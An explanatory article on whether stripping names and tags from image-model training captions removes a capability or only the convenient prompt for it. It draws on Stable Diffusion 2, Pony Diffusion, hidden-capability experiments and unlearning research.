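# Does removing identifying labels from training data make a capability unreachable?

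## What conditioning labels do and what it means to withhold them

Generative models learn to produce images or text from very large collections of examples. Many of those examples come with words attached, such as a picture's caption, a document's web address or a topic tag. Training associates the words with the content, so a user who later types the words gets content of that kind. A conditioning label is any name, tag, caption word or topic marker that works this way. Developers who want to keep users from accessing an ability sometimes delete only the label and leave the content in the training set. This may prevent the model from learning the ability, or the model may still learn it but lack a convenient way for users to prompt it. Someone typing prompts would see the same results in both cases.

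### How a label comes to work

Most text-to-image systems are diffusion models or close relatives, which generate a picture by removing noise in many small steps. Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, set out the design behind Stable Diffusion, a family of image models whose weights anyone can download. One network compresses each training picture into a smaller grid of numbers, z. The training program then mixes random noise ε into z, more or less of it depending on a step number t, and a second network has to predict that noise from the noisy grid z_t and the caption y. Training minimises the average squared error of the prediction:

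L = E ‖ε − ε_θ(z_t, t, τ(y))‖²

Here ε_θ is the noise-predicting network and τ is the text encoder, a network that turns words into numbers. To make a picture, the system starts from pure noise and removes the predicted noise step by step, using the user's prompt in place of the training caption.

The formula doesn't refer to names or styles, so a caption matters only as far as it helps the network predict the noise. If the words "by Odile Karsten" (an invented painter) regularly accompany green skies and heavy outlines, the network makes smaller errors by using the name, and training strengthens the connection between the name and those features. If the name is missing from the captions, the network still has to denoise the green skies.

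The text encoder turns each word or piece of a word into an embedding, a vector made up of a long list of numbers. The image network uses these vectors through cross-attention, in which each region of the unfinished picture receives a weighted mixture of them, with more weight on the words that match what is already there (*Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning*, 2026). Stable Diffusion uses a fixed encoder from CLIP (*GLIGEN*, 2023), a pair of networks that learned from 400 million image-caption pairs to place a picture and its caption close together in a shared space (*Style Transfer to Calvin and Hobbes comics using Stable Diffusion*, 2023). Newer systems use large language models as encoders, though they may not need them. In *Text-to-Image Models Need Less from Text Encoders Than You Think*, Spingarn, Cohen and colleagues (2026) replaced each word's vector with an average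 taken over unrelated sentences, which preserved only the word and its position. Three recent image models still followed prompts about as well as before, so much of a name's effect on the image comes from its own vector, regardless of the rest of the sentence.

The encoder is usually a separately pretrained text model, which *Text-to-Image Generative Modeling Without Language Pretraining* (Chandrasegaran, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes as the predominant design. Cutting Karsten's name from the image captions does not change such an encoder. The name still produces a vector, possibly one that already lies near her paintings, but the image network has not been trained to turn that vector into her style. In a model that learns all its words from its own captions, as the paper's model does, the missing name would be a sequence of word fragments with no connection to her.

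Names get into captions mostly through the web. *A Picture is Worth a Thousand Words* (2023) points out that Stable Diffusion's dataset, LAION, takes its captions from alt text, the description that a web page stores behind an image. A gallery's alt text is a natural place for a painter's name. Image models also routinely learn from pictures without captions. Chandrasegaran and colleagues note that it is standard practice to drop the caption from a fraction of training examples (10% in their case). This is done because, at generation time, the system compares its predictions with and without the prompt and exaggerates the difference.

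Language models can use labels too. In *CTRL* (2019), Keskar, McCann and colleagues put a control code c before each training text x, so their model learned p(x|c), the probability of a text given its code, instead of the p(x) that an ordinary language model learns. Given the opening words "A knife", the model produced a passage with a scream and a spider after the code Horror, and a four-star product review after Reviews. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), Gao, Wettig and colleagues used web addresses as the codes for the first 90% of training and left them out for the rest. Their 1.6-billion-parameter model matched an ordinary one with 33% less data, and starting a prompt with Wikipedia's address led to less toxic text. Finer labels seem to help more, and a painter's name is a very fine label. In *Beyond URLs* (2025), models with fine-grained labels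 needed 60 billion tokens (word pieces) to reach the level that standard training reached after 100 billion, while coarse labels made no noticeable difference.

### Four ways to withhold a painter

Suppose a dataset holds 600 paintings by Odile Karsten, with captions like "Harbour at dusk by Odile Karsten, oil on canvas", and a developer does not want users to get new paintings in Karsten's style on request. People often conflate four different measures the developer might take.

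The developer can cut the name and keep the painting, so that the caption becomes "Harbour at dusk, oil on canvas". This is label removal in the strict sense, and the network still trains on all 600 works. People usually cite Stable Diffusion 2, on which many artists' names stopped working, as the public case. Labels can also disappear by accident. The developers of Stable Diffusion 3 used a second model to write new captions for their images. *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) warns that such captions may make the image model "forget about certain concepts" missing from the captioning model's knowledge, so the developers kept the original caption half the time.

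If the developer replaces the name with an opaque string, "by zq81f", the name stops working in prompts, but the string still marks the 600 paintings as belonging together, which is most of what the name did. Gao and colleagues replaced each of their web addresses with a random string, and the average score over ten tasks was 56.7 with either version. They measured general performance and did not test whether a given string calls up its own source, so the result shows that a label can help training without being readable, but only suggests that it could call up its source. The developer has made the label secret without removing it, so anyone who learned Karsten's string could presumably type it into a prompt.

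Deleting the paintings is data filtering. Developers hesitate to do it because filters miss things and the discarded data may be useful for something else. Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023), in *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, argue that heavy filtering makes a language model much less capable. They instead kept offensive text, marked each passage as good or bad, and generated only from the "good" marker. The average toxicity score fell from 0.0141 to 0.0011. This is the reverse of label removal, because the developer keeps the content and adds a label in order to steer away from it. The "bad" marker also stays in the model's vocabulary, so anyone who can type it can prompt the model with it.

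Finally, the developer can train on everything, including the name, and afterwards train the finished model not to respond to "Odile Karsten". Researchers call this unlearning, or concept erasure when the model makes images. Pham, Marshall and colleagues (2023), in *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models*, examined seven such methods and concluded that they may amount to a kind of input filtering, which leaves the concept in the model and reachable through other inputs. People often cite findings like this against label removal as well, but they may not apply, because an erased model had once learned to link the name to the style, while a model trained on Karsten's work without the name never did.

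### Reachable by whom, and at what price

A capability is reachable if someone with a stated kind of access and a stated budget can get the model to show it. Calling a capability "unreachable" means little without specifying both.

The lowest level of access is ordinary prompting, which is all that users of a hosted service normally have. Someone with a copy of the model can also search directly over the vectors that words are converted into, for instance by textual inversion, which finds a vector from a few example pictures. They can also change activations, the intermediate numbers that the network computes on its way to an output, by adding the direction that corresponds to "blue" or to "heavy outlines". The last level is changing the weights by fine-tuning, which means continuing to train a finished model on new examples. This can take little compute. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the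 original weight matrix W stays frozen and training adjusts only a small addition, giving W + BA, where B and A are thin matrices. A 1,000 by 1,000 matrix has a million weights, while a rank 8 addition to it has 16,000.

Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, show how much the level of access to a model can matter. They trained small diffusion models on large red, large blue and small red circles, then asked for small blue ones, which the models had never seen. Some runs succeeded with ordinary prompts after about 8,000 training steps, while others kept failing. Every run succeeded from about 6,000 steps when the researchers changed the model's activations or pushed colour values in the input beyond their normal strength. Testing one of these models at step 7,000 with prompts alone would therefore have missed the capability.

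### Comparing with a model that never saw the content

Success after fine-tuning is weak evidence that a model already had an ability, because fine-tuning can also teach it. A model fine-tuned on fifty Karsten paintings may paint like Karsten whether or not it had seen her work before. Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026) make the general point in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* that a latent ability and an absent one can start from identical performance and both improve with more data. The training method doesn't settle the question either, because both supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning can bring out accessible behaviour or create new behaviour, according to *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026).

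The comparison requires a control model, built in the same way on the same data but without Karsten's paintings. Both models are fine-tuned by the same recipe until they reach a fixed target, such as a classifier attributing 80% of their generated pictures to Karsten. T_absent is the number of examples or amount of compute the control model needs to reach the target, and T_unlabelled is the same measure for the label-stripped model. If the ratio T_absent / T_unlabelled is near 1, the label-stripped model had no head start, which means it had no hidden ability. A large ratio means the ability was already there but had no label to call it up. The figures below are invented and are given in hours of computing on one graphics processor.

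| Invented case | T_absent | T_unlabelled | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Style learned, no name attached | 40 | 1 | 40 |
| Style never learned | 40 | 36 | 1.1 |
| Style easy for any model to pick up | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Style learned, but costly to bring out | 40,000 | 1,000 | 40 |

The ratio shows whether something was hidden, and T_unlabelled shows whether a given person has enough time to get it. The answers to these two questions differ in the last two rows. An easy style has a ratio near 1 and is within anyone's reach, so deleting the paintings would hardly have helped either. In the other row the ratio is 40, but 1,000 hours would stop most hobbyists. If a plain prompt already hits the target, T_unlabelled is zero and there is nothing to compare.

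Unlearning researchers use roughly the inverse of this measure. The Anamnesis Index, which *CovarNav* (2023) credits to Chundawat and colleagues, is the time an unlearned model takes to relearn the forgotten data, divided by the time a model that never had the data takes to learn it. According to the survey *Machine Unlearning* (2024), a value near 1 indicates that the information is gone, and a much lower value indicates that some remains. An index of 0.025 would correspond to a ratio of 40. Other researchers fix the amount of retraining and measure how much the model relearns. *Learning with Unlearning* (2026) uses five passes over the forgotten data for this test, and its main measures use a model retrained without the data as the reference. All of these results depend on the target score and the training recipe, and *Efficient Unlearning through Maximizing Relearning Convergence Delay*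 (2026) notes that relearning time offers limited insight into how the learning progressed. A full curve of score against number of examples, for both models, is better evidence than a single ratio.

### Three competing answers

There is decent support for the view that removing labels is cosmetic. On this view, the network is still trained to model every picture it sees, and the label only serves to request a particular kind. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, trained language models on artificial grammars with and without labels for the grammar in use. The models without labels inferred the hidden category from the text itself, and did so better than the models with labels when prompts were very short. However, users want a model to produce a category on request, which is harder than recognising it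 from a sample.

Others think removing labels is useful because it makes a capability harder to reach. They can accept nearly all of the view that removal is cosmetic and still reply that most people can only type prompts and will soon give up. Donoway and colleagues observe that bringing out a latent ability may take minimal data and compute, so the barrier is low, but it still exists. It may be enough to stop users of a hosted service that accepts only text. The argument looks much weaker to me for a model with public weights, because one determined person can find a substitute vector or train a small LoRA file and then post it for everyone else.

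It is also possible that removing the label does prevent access, because the model needed the label to separate the content from its surroundings. Park and colleagues tested something similar by masking the word "red" in captions for red triangles. With half the captions masked, ordinary prompts for a blue triangle failed in three of five runs, but exaggerated prompts still succeeded, so the models had the ability even when ordinary prompts didn't elicit it. With all the captions masked, the models produced a red triangle when prompted for a blue one, because they had fused colour with shape. They could still easily produce red triangles but had lost control over the colour. The experiment used tiny pictures with two colours and two shapes. For Karsten, the equivalent would be a style that the model merges with "oil on canvas" and cannot produce separately. The same experiments found that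 models learn a concept faster the more it changes the pixels, which suggests that the style of a painter who makes skies green would be harder to lose in this way than that of one who paints like her contemporaries.

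## Image models released without working artist names

Stability AI released version 2 of its image model, Stable Diffusion, in November 2022. Greg Rutkowski is a game and fantasy artist whose name had been popular in prompts, but users soon found that adding "in the style of Greg Rutkowski" no longer produced anything like his work. Some critics suggested that the company had blocked artists' names or removed their pictures from the training data. Its founder, Emad Mostaque, denied both and said the results had changed because the new version used a different text encoder, according to The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*. Stability AI did filter adult images out of the training data, but Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology is like a sprint*, reports that the artists' names failed because of how the system encodes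 text. The names apparently stayed in the captions, so the best-known case of missing names is not really an example of label removal.

### How a new text encoder weakened the names

Version 1 used OpenAI's CLIP to process its prompts. CLIP had been trained on captioned pictures that OpenAI never published, and it already contained a good deal of information about artists. *VQGAN-CLIP* (2022) demonstrated this by using CLIP to steer a separate image generator towards prompts such as "a painting by" followed by a name. For each of six such pictures, Google's reverse image search returned a real painting by the named artist as the closest match.

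For version 2, Stability AI replaced CLIP with OpenCLIP, an encoder from LAION, the group that also compiled the training images. "OpenAI had loads of celebrities and artists, LAION does not," Mostaque wrote. If OpenCLIP was trained on few pictures captioned with Rutkowski's name, the vectors it produces for that name carry little information about his style. The image network can still learn the connection from its own captions, because any distinctive vector can serve as a label, but it has less information from the encoder to build on. If this explanation is right, the swap should most affect artists whose names appear in few captions, while famous artists' names should remain usable.

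The evidence roughly fits. Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, found Van Gogh's style throughout the pictures that Stable Diffusion 2 made from his name. Willison (2022), in *29th November 2022*, noted that Rutkowski's name had stopped working, but gave a prompt with Salvador Dali's name as an example of what worked well. By contrast, *Adversarial Perturbations Cannot Reliably Protect Artists From Generative AI* (2024) reports that version 2.1, when given the names of several contemporary artists, could mimic none of them, as judged by eye. The study needed artists whom the model could not already imitate, so they are not a fair sample of living artists.

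In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) estimate how many training pictures an image model needs before it can imitate a person or style. They took four sets of 400 artists or public figures, generated 1,000 images for each name, and scored how closely the results resembled the training pictures of that person or style. They then sorted the names by number of training pictures and looked for the point where the scores jump, which they call the imitation threshold.

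| Names | Threshold in versions 1.1 and 1.5 (images) | Threshold in version 2.1 (images) |
|---|---|---|
| Classical artists | 112 | 185 |
| Modern artists | 198 | 241 |
| Politicians | 234 | 369 |
| Celebrities | 364 | 527 |

By these figures, users would be able to imitate a modern artist with 220 captioned pictures by name in version 1 but not in version 2. Van Gogh, with about 213,000, is far above both thresholds. Every artist's name became less effective as a prompt, and how much that mattered depended on how many captions the artist had.

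Verma and colleagues think the encoder is the main reason. They point out that all five version 1 releases use CLIP and have nearly the same threshold for politicians (234 in four of them, 252 in the other). However, those releases also share a training dataset, so the data could explain the agreement just as well. The image counts for version 2.1 may also be too high. Verma and colleagues treat it as trained on LAION-5B, a set of 5.85 billion captioned images, but Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion 2.0 Release* describes a subset chosen for visual appeal and then filtered to remove adult content. If the network was trained on fewer pictures of an artist than the researchers counted, its threshold would look higher even with the old encoder.

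Version 2.1 partly tests whether the encoder caused the loss, because Stability AI kept OpenCLIP but loosened the adult-content filter and trained the model further. The earlier filter had wrongly discarded many harmless pictures and sharply reduced the number of people in the dataset. Stability AI's *Stable Diffusion v2.1 and DreamStudio Updates 7-Dec 22* (2022) says that many old prompts worked again and that the model was much better at various art styles. The encoder alone can't explain the loss of any ability that returned in version 2.1. However, the announcement names no artists and gives no measurements, so it doesn't show how much of the original loss came from the filter.

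For many of the names that "stopped working", nobody had also established that they worked before. Moayeri and colleagues trained a classifier that could identify 89.3% of 372 artists from sets of their real paintings. Given pictures that three image models had made from the artists' names and titles, it identified an average of only 20.2%. Two of those models, Stable Diffusion 1.4 and a variant called OpenJourney, are not part of the version 2 series. *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists* (2023) was more favorable, describing version 1.5 as broadly successful on 70 artists. But it judged the images with CLIP, the same family of model that version 1.5 uses to read its prompts, so the two may represent an artist's style in similar ways.

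### Pony Diffusion and the deliberate removal of names

Pony Diffusion V6 is much closer to strict label removal. It is a fine-tuned version of SDXL, a later Stability AI model, and specialises in cartoon and animal characters. According to its model page, *Pony Diffusion V6*, it learned from about 2.6 million images, all tagged and about half also captioned in detail, and its developer removed the artists' names. The model recognises many characters by name, including obscure ones. Its training could therefore link a name to a look when the name was present, which makes it more likely that artists' names would also have worked if the developer had kept them.

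The developer, who goes by AstraliteHeart, left out working artist names on principle. In *Towards Pony Diffusion V7*, AstraliteHeart wrote that the model was meant to encourage users' own creativity, "not to replicate the styles of others", but acknowledged that artist tags improve the output and help users keep a consistent look, and that a model without them is at a considerable disadvantage. V6 let users describe a style in words instead, which worked adequately but had limits. More advanced techniques for controlling style worked less well than hoped.

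Users made up for the missing names with LoRAs, the small add-on files described earlier. AstraliteHeart took the exceptional popularity of one user's collection of style LoRAs as proof that people needed better control. Equestria Daily's *The AI Warnings Continue*, an alarmed post on a My Little Pony fan site, counted about 25 artists whose styles people had copied this way. Training each file took 20 to 100 pictures and between an hour and half a day on a gaming graphics card. Anyone could then download the file and use it by putting it in a folder. Removing the names therefore created real work, but mostly for the first person who wanted a given style. These files don't show that V6 had already learned the styles, since a LoRA can also teach a model a new one.

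The removal may also have been incomplete. Some users report that V6 changes a picture's style in response to certain opaque strings that appear to stand in for artists' names. If they are right, the developer hid part of the labelling instead of deleting it.

Other features of V6 make it hard to interpret as an experiment. The developer ran an opt-out programme and filtered the training images to match, so some artists' pictures were removed as well as their names. A user who fails to get a particular style can't tell whether the pictures were removed or only the name. V6 was also fine-tuned from SDXL, which had already trained on many captioned pictures, and fine-tuning may have weakened any artists' names it knew without erasing them. According to the model page, V6 sometimes adds fake signatures to its pictures, and users struggle to get rid of them even by telling the model to leave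 them out, which suggests that V6 learned things nobody wanted it to produce.

For V7, AstraliteHeart planned to give users some control over style without restoring artists' names to the captions. *Captioning and prompting primer for V7* explains how the developers used the names to create style tags. They first trained a network to recognise which artist had made each picture. The network learned to represent each picture as a list of numbers, with similar styles close together. The developers used these numbers to sort the training images into 2,048 groups and discarded those that lacked diversity, leaving about 1,800. They then added the tag of the nearest remaining group to each image's caption. Each tag is supposed to produce a look shared by several artists, never that of a single artist.

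This is label replacement, and it would be a more interesting test if the tags had worked well. *Long path to V7 and beyond* reports that their effect is limited. The word "portrait", for example, pushes the model towards photographs whatever the style tag. The developers blame too little training, problems with the data and a new text encoder, T5, which learned from text alone. *Pony V7*, the model card, confirms that artists' names were absent from this version too. The developers had also moved from SDXL to a different base model, AuraFlow, and expanded the training set to about 10 million images, so comparing V6 with V7 can't isolate the effect of the tags. Nor does a weak tag mean that the model failed to learn the style it labels.

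### Names lost when developers clean up captions

Captions often lack names even when nobody has removed them. Verma and colleagues searched a sample of 100,000 images for the faces of ten famous people. They found Abraham Lincoln in 52, and only one of those captions mentioned him. At that rate, the full dataset of 2.3 billion images would contain about 1.17 million pictures of Lincoln without his name. The researchers considered the omissions negligible because they make up only 0.051% of the dataset, and they found none for several of the other people. But a million pictures is far more than a threshold of a few hundred. Even if the face recogniser was wrong about many of them, a model that draws Lincoln on request has probably also trained on many pictures of him whose captions don't name him.

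Other datasets, such as Google's Conceptual Captions and its larger successor, CC12M, deliberately replace people's names with generic words or a placeholder. *COSMOS* (2021), a project for detecting misleading uses of news photographs, uses software to replace each name in a caption with a category, so a named man watching smoke over the town of Granby becomes a "person" watching smoke over a "location". "Harbour at dusk by Odile Karsten" would become "Harbour at dusk by person", and every other painter's name would also become "person". A model trained on these captions could still learn to distinguish credited pictures from uncredited ones, but it could not use the captions to tell Karsten's work from that of other painters.

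Such cleaning has to remove every form of a name. Verma and colleagues noticed that Stable Diffusion imitated the actress Thandiwe Newton surprisingly well for someone with 172 pictures under that name. Another 12,177 pictures appear under "Thandie Newton", and the text encoder gives the two spellings nearly identical vectors. A developer who deleted only the more common spelling would leave a working label behind. The painter Gustav Adolf Mossa likewise has 19 pictures under his full name and 15,850 under "Mossa".

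Replacing captions with ones written by a model can remove names on a much larger scale. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions*, by Betker, Goh and colleagues, describes how OpenAI trained a captioning model and used it to relabel the training images for DALL-E 3. OpenAI wanted image models to follow detailed prompts more closely, and thought that noisy web captions were preventing this. It tried human captions, short generated ones and detailed generated ones, and settled on a mixture with 95% generated captions. If the captioner never recognised Karsten, about 30 of her 600 paintings would keep a caption with her name in it, compared with 300 under the half-and-half mixture that Stable Diffusion 3 used. Whether 30 would be enough is unknown, because the thresholds above come from other models with other captions.

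A captioner may well recognize a Van Gogh and write his name, so this kind of loss probably falls hardest on obscure artists, as the encoder swap did. Developers often try to undo the loss. *CapsFusion* (2023) notes that generated captions read smoothly but often leave out real-world details, and it uses a language model to merge them with the original web captions, with instructions to keep such details. OpenAI offers DALL-E 3 as a hosted service, so an outsider whose prompt fails can't tell whether the cause is a missing label or a prompt filter. *CommonCanvas* (2024) combined generated captions with a new collection of openly licensed images, so the effect of changing the labels can't be separated from the effect of changing the images.

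### What a control model would add

These releases show that a name can stop working in prompts while the pictures, or most of them, stay in the training set. That is a loss of access for someone who only types prompts. The releases don't show what the image network learned from the pictures once the name was gone or too weak to use, because no developer released a matching model trained without those pictures.

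For Stable Diffusion 2, the first step would be to measure how the text encoder affected artist names by training the same network twice on the same filtered images, once with CLIP and once with OpenCLIP. Testing whether Rutkowski's style was still in the model would also require a control model trained without his pictures. Verma and colleagues considered a similar experiment, in which they would train a series of models on different numbers of pictures by one artist. They put the cost at about $10 million for an artist with 100,000 pictures, and estimated their thresholds from existing models instead.

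Starting with Pony Diffusion would take less compute, since its developers fine-tune an existing model, SDXL. They could make one version with the artists' names, one without the names and one without the artists' pictures. But SDXL's training data may already include those pictures, so even the last version might not be a true control. Testing with an artist whose work appeared after SDXL was trained would avoid this problem.

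Measuring whether names still work is much easier. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (2025) provides 1.95 million generated images covering 110 artists, for training and testing classifiers that predict which artist the prompt named. Running such a classifier on V6's images could show whether any names still worked after the removal. But if it did no better than chance, the result would not distinguish between a model that had learned every style without a name and one that had learned none of them.

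## What a model learns about content that has no label

Once a developer has cut Odile Karsten's name from the dataset, her paintings have captions such as "Harbour at dusk, oil on canvas", and so do many other painters' works. A model that fits this data well learns a mixture of all their styles:

p(x|c) = Σ_s p(s|c) p(x|s,c)

Here x is a picture, c is its caption and s is a style. The share of pictures with caption c that are in style s is p(s|c), and p(x|s,c) is the probability of a particular picture within that style. Karsten's paintings make up one component of the mixture. Her name was a quick way to select that component, which remains after the name is deleted. Deleting the name may even make her style slightly easier to come across, because a plain request for a harbour at dusk drew mostly on other painters when her captions included her name, and now her paintings are among those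 the plain caption describes.

Diffusion models don't calculate these probabilities, but the same mixture shapes the noise predictions they learn. The prediction with the lowest average squared error is

ε*(z_t, c) = Σ_s p(s|z_t, c) ε*_s(z_t, c)

where ε*_s is the best prediction for a picture known to be in style s. The weights now depend on the unfinished picture z_t. At the start of generation z_t is almost pure noise, so each style's weight is close to its share of the training pictures. If a green sky and heavy outlines begin to emerge, Karsten's weight rises, and in the last steps the network predicts noise much as it would for one of her paintings. To do this well, it has to recognise her style in a half-finished picture and continue it, whether or not the style has a name.

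### How hard a rare style is to find

If the dataset contains six million paintings, Karsten's 600 make up 1 in 10,000. If her share is also the same for every caption, a user who keeps asking for an oil painting will get one in her style about once in 10,000 pictures. The chance of getting at least one is 63% after 10,000 tries and 95% after about 30,000.

We can also express this rarity in bits, each of which halves the number of possibilities. Picking out a style with a share of 1 in 10,000 takes log2(10,000), or about 13.3 bits. Karsten's name supplied all of them. A description such as "green sky, heavy black outlines" might raise her share to 1 in 50, which supplies 7.6 bits and leaves log2(50), or about 5.6. The user can supply the remaining bits by generating about 50 pictures and keeping the one that looks right. At five seconds a picture, that takes about four minutes, compared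 with 14 hours for 10,000 pictures. This requires someone who can recognise the style, and finding one picture doesn't make the next easier to find.

These numbers apply only if the model has enough capacity to represent rare styles and training makes it do so. Training may not, because if the network ignored Karsten's style entirely and its error on her paintings doubled, its average error would rise by only 0.01%. A small network, or one that stops training early, could reduce its error more by improving on common styles. It might then fail to learn her style, or blend it with similar styles until nothing it produces looks like her work. It could also memorise a few of her paintings without learning to make new ones. The imitation thresholds in the previous section, which range from 112 to 527 pictures, don't show whether 600 are enough, because they were measured for people and artists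 whose names were in the captions.

### Categories that a model works out for itself

There is direct evidence that language models can learn an unlabelled mixture, at least when its components are common. Higuchi and colleagues write the same sum for text:

p(y|x) = ∫ p(y|x,G) p(G|x) dG

Here x is the start of a text, y is its continuation, and G is the hidden category, which is an artificial grammar in the experiments. To continue the text well, the model has to estimate from x which grammar produced it.

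The grammars have five levels with two possible sets of rules at each, giving 32 combinations. Labels in front of a sentence can identify the rules that produced it. The researchers trained some models without labels and others with labels for one, three or all five levels, masking the labels on half of the sentences. They then tested every model without labels by giving it the start of a sentence and checking whether it completed the sentence grammatically.

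| Symbols in the prompt | Grammatical completions, trained without labels | Grammatical completions, trained with all five labels |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0% | 0% |
| 5 | 81% | 0% |
| 10 | 83% | 74% |
| 25 | 82% | 83% |
| 50 | 83% | 82% |

Training with labels apparently weakened the models' ability to identify a grammar from the text, because the labels so often supplied the answer. Classifiers given the activations of the fully labelled models after five symbols identified the grammar no better than chance. The gap between these models and the others closed with longer prompts. All the models predicted the next symbol about equally well when tested without labels, so leaving labels out of training had not made models worse at modelling the sentences.

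Each of these grammars accounts for about 1 sentence in 32, so the experiment is weak evidence about a style that makes up 1 picture in 10,000. The test also accepts any sentence that the pooled rules allow, so a model could pass it without being able to keep to one grammar on request. A user of an image model wants it to produce a chosen style on request.

### Abilities that plain prompts miss

Park and colleagues studied the gap between what an image model can produce and what it produces when asked. Their models had to draw small blue circles without having seen any. The training set had 2,048 pictures of each of the other combinations of size and colour, all only 32 by 32 pixels. Instead of a written prompt, the models received a short list of numbers for colour and size. A separate classifier, which had made no mistakes on real pictures, judged the results.

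The researchers asked in three ways. A plain prompt used the kind of values that the model had seen in training, where blue might be 0.4 red, 0.4 green and 0.6 blue. What they call overprompting pushed the colour further, up to 0.05, 0.05 and 0.95. The remaining method, a latent intervention, left the prompt alone and altered h, the vector that the network computes from it:

h′ = h + α h_blue − β h_large

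This adds more of the direction for "blue" and removes some of the direction for "large". The researchers tried four values each for α and β. Both manipulations worked from about step 6,000, earlier and more reliably than plain prompts did.

The same manipulations failed on versions of the models from before step 6,000, which is evidence that the interventions did not simply force blue into the picture. Strengthening the prompt with guidance, the standard technique of exaggerating the difference that a prompt makes, also helped only after that step. The researchers also took the small module that converts the prompt into h from the end of training and put it into earlier versions of the model. In some runs, the earlier versions could then draw small blue circles from a plain prompt, at around the same step where the interventions had begun to work. In those runs, the rest of the network already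 had the ability, and later training mainly connected it to the prompt. In other runs, this swap failed.

The researchers repeated the experiment on CelebA, a collection of celebrity photographs. They trained a model on men with and without hats and women without hats, then asked for women with hats. Plain prompts failed throughout two million training steps, but latent interventions began to succeed at around 500,000, so testing with prompts alone would have missed the ability.

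These experiments are good evidence that a model can have an ability even when a prompt fails to elicit it. They are weaker evidence about Karsten, because no labels were removed. The models had learned "small" and "blue" from labelled pictures and had just never seen the two together, whereas a model trained on Karsten's unnamed paintings has seen her style many times but has no prompt for it. Park and colleagues propose that generative models generally have hidden abilities, but acknowledge that most of their evidence comes from simple synthetic pictures.

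### Properties that merge with the remaining words

Park and colleagues' experiment with masked captions, described earlier, comes closer to label removal. When they masked the word "red" in every caption for red triangles, models asked for a blue triangle produced a red one. As they masked the word in a larger share of those captions, the models learned more slowly and the triangles they produced shifted from blue through purple to red.

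With half of the captions masked, overprompting reached 100% accuracy after about 1,000 steps, while plain prompts were still failing in some runs after 2,000 steps. The paper reports overprompting only for the half-masked case, so it does not show whether a stronger push towards blue would have worked on the fully masked models.

Once "red" is removed from every triangle caption, the word "triangle" appears only with red shapes. Making triangles red never causes an error in training, and no caption gives the network a reason to treat their colour as a separate choice, so it learns that "triangle" means a red triangle.

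Ordinary captions can have the same effect, because people rarely mention what they take for granted, such as that a strawberry is red. Park and colleagues show that PixArt-α, a full-scale image model, drew a red strawberry when prompted for a yellow one.

The effect on Karsten's style would depend on what else her captions say. If she painted every kind of subject, none of the remaining words is especially associated with her style, and it remains a rare component of the output for each of them. But if she painted almost nothing except harbours at dusk, and 600 of the 900 paintings captioned "harbour at dusk" are hers, then two out of three pictures made from that phrase would be in her style. Selecting it would take only about 0.6 bits. The developer would have turned an ordinary phrase into her label, and people who had never heard of her would get her style without asking for it. But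 they might not be able to get a mountain in that style, or be sure of getting a harbour without it.

Some people deliberately leave words out of captions to get this effect. *CLASP* (Gromski, Krukowski and colleagues, 2026) teaches Stable Diffusion 1.5 to draw particular objects from four to seven photographs each. It keeps the original model frozen and uses a second network to generate a LoRA for each object. If every caption for a certain backpack calls it red, the word "red" already accounts for the colour, so the LoRA need not encode it. The prompt "a photo of backpack" then produces a grey backpack. When "red" was removed from the captions, the LoRA encoded the colour, and the same prompt produced a red backpack.

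They measured the effect with DINO similarity, which uses an image-recognition network to score how closely the generated pictures match the reference photographs.

| Object | Words removed | Captions that had them | Change in DINO similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Backpack | "red" | 6 of 6 | +0.054 |
| Duck toy | "yellow rubber" | 4 of 4 | +0.124 |
| Cat | "fluffy" | 1 of 5 | −0.002 |
| Seven others, on average | none | – | +0.002 |

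The average over all ten rose from 0.601 to 0.620. Almost all of that comes from the backpack and the duck, whose captions had all contained the missing words. Both changes are well above the roughly 0.009 that the researchers treat as noise, though they rest on a single training run of each version. The pattern fits the explanation well, because objects whose captions hardly changed showed no effect. For 90 more subjects, Gromski and colleagues had a language model write 515 captions on this principle, describing what varied between photographs and omitting what stayed the same.

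The method makes merging particularly likely because the photographs all show the same red backpack, and the part of the LoRA that processes the prompt acts only on the word "backpack". A model that learns from six million paintings has no single word tied to Karsten in this way. The result still goes against the idea that people can keep a property out of a model by not mentioning it, because here leaving the word out made the model produce the property by default.

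### Whether a style gets a control of its own

A style that doesn't merge with another word may still be hard to use if nothing inside the network corresponds to that style alone. Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unlabelled data cannot guarantee that a network will represent each property separately. When several independent properties generate the data, infinitely many other sets of properties would produce exactly the same data, with each new property mixing all of the original ones.

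A simple case shows how this works. Let a be the greenness of the sky and b the heaviness of the outlines, and suppose that they vary independently, each following a standard bell curve. Now define

u = (a + b)/√2 and v = (a − b)/√2

The values u and v are also independent and follow the same bell curve as a and b. A model that works with u and v can therefore produce the same paintings in the same proportions as one that works with a and b. But raising u makes the sky greener and the outlines heavier at once. Nothing in the pictures shows that a and b are the "real" properties, so the learning method has to favour them on some other basis.

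This is consistent with the mixture argument, since both models produce every painting equally well. They differ only in whether one internal control matches something a person would name. The theorem also concerns properties that vary continuously and data with no labels. Karsten's identity, however, is a category, and a real image model has captions for almost everything else. Locatello and colleagues stress that separation may still be possible in practice because real data has structure that a suitable method can exploit, a point they repeat in a longer version of the paper, *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020). Park and colleagues also argue that modern generative models separate at least some properties, despite the impossibility results.

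For the 2018 paper, researchers trained more than 12,000 models on seven sets of simple pictures, using six methods designed to separate the pictures' properties. How well a model separated them depended more on its random starting point and settings than on the method. Some models separated the properties well, but the researchers found no way to tell which ones without labels.

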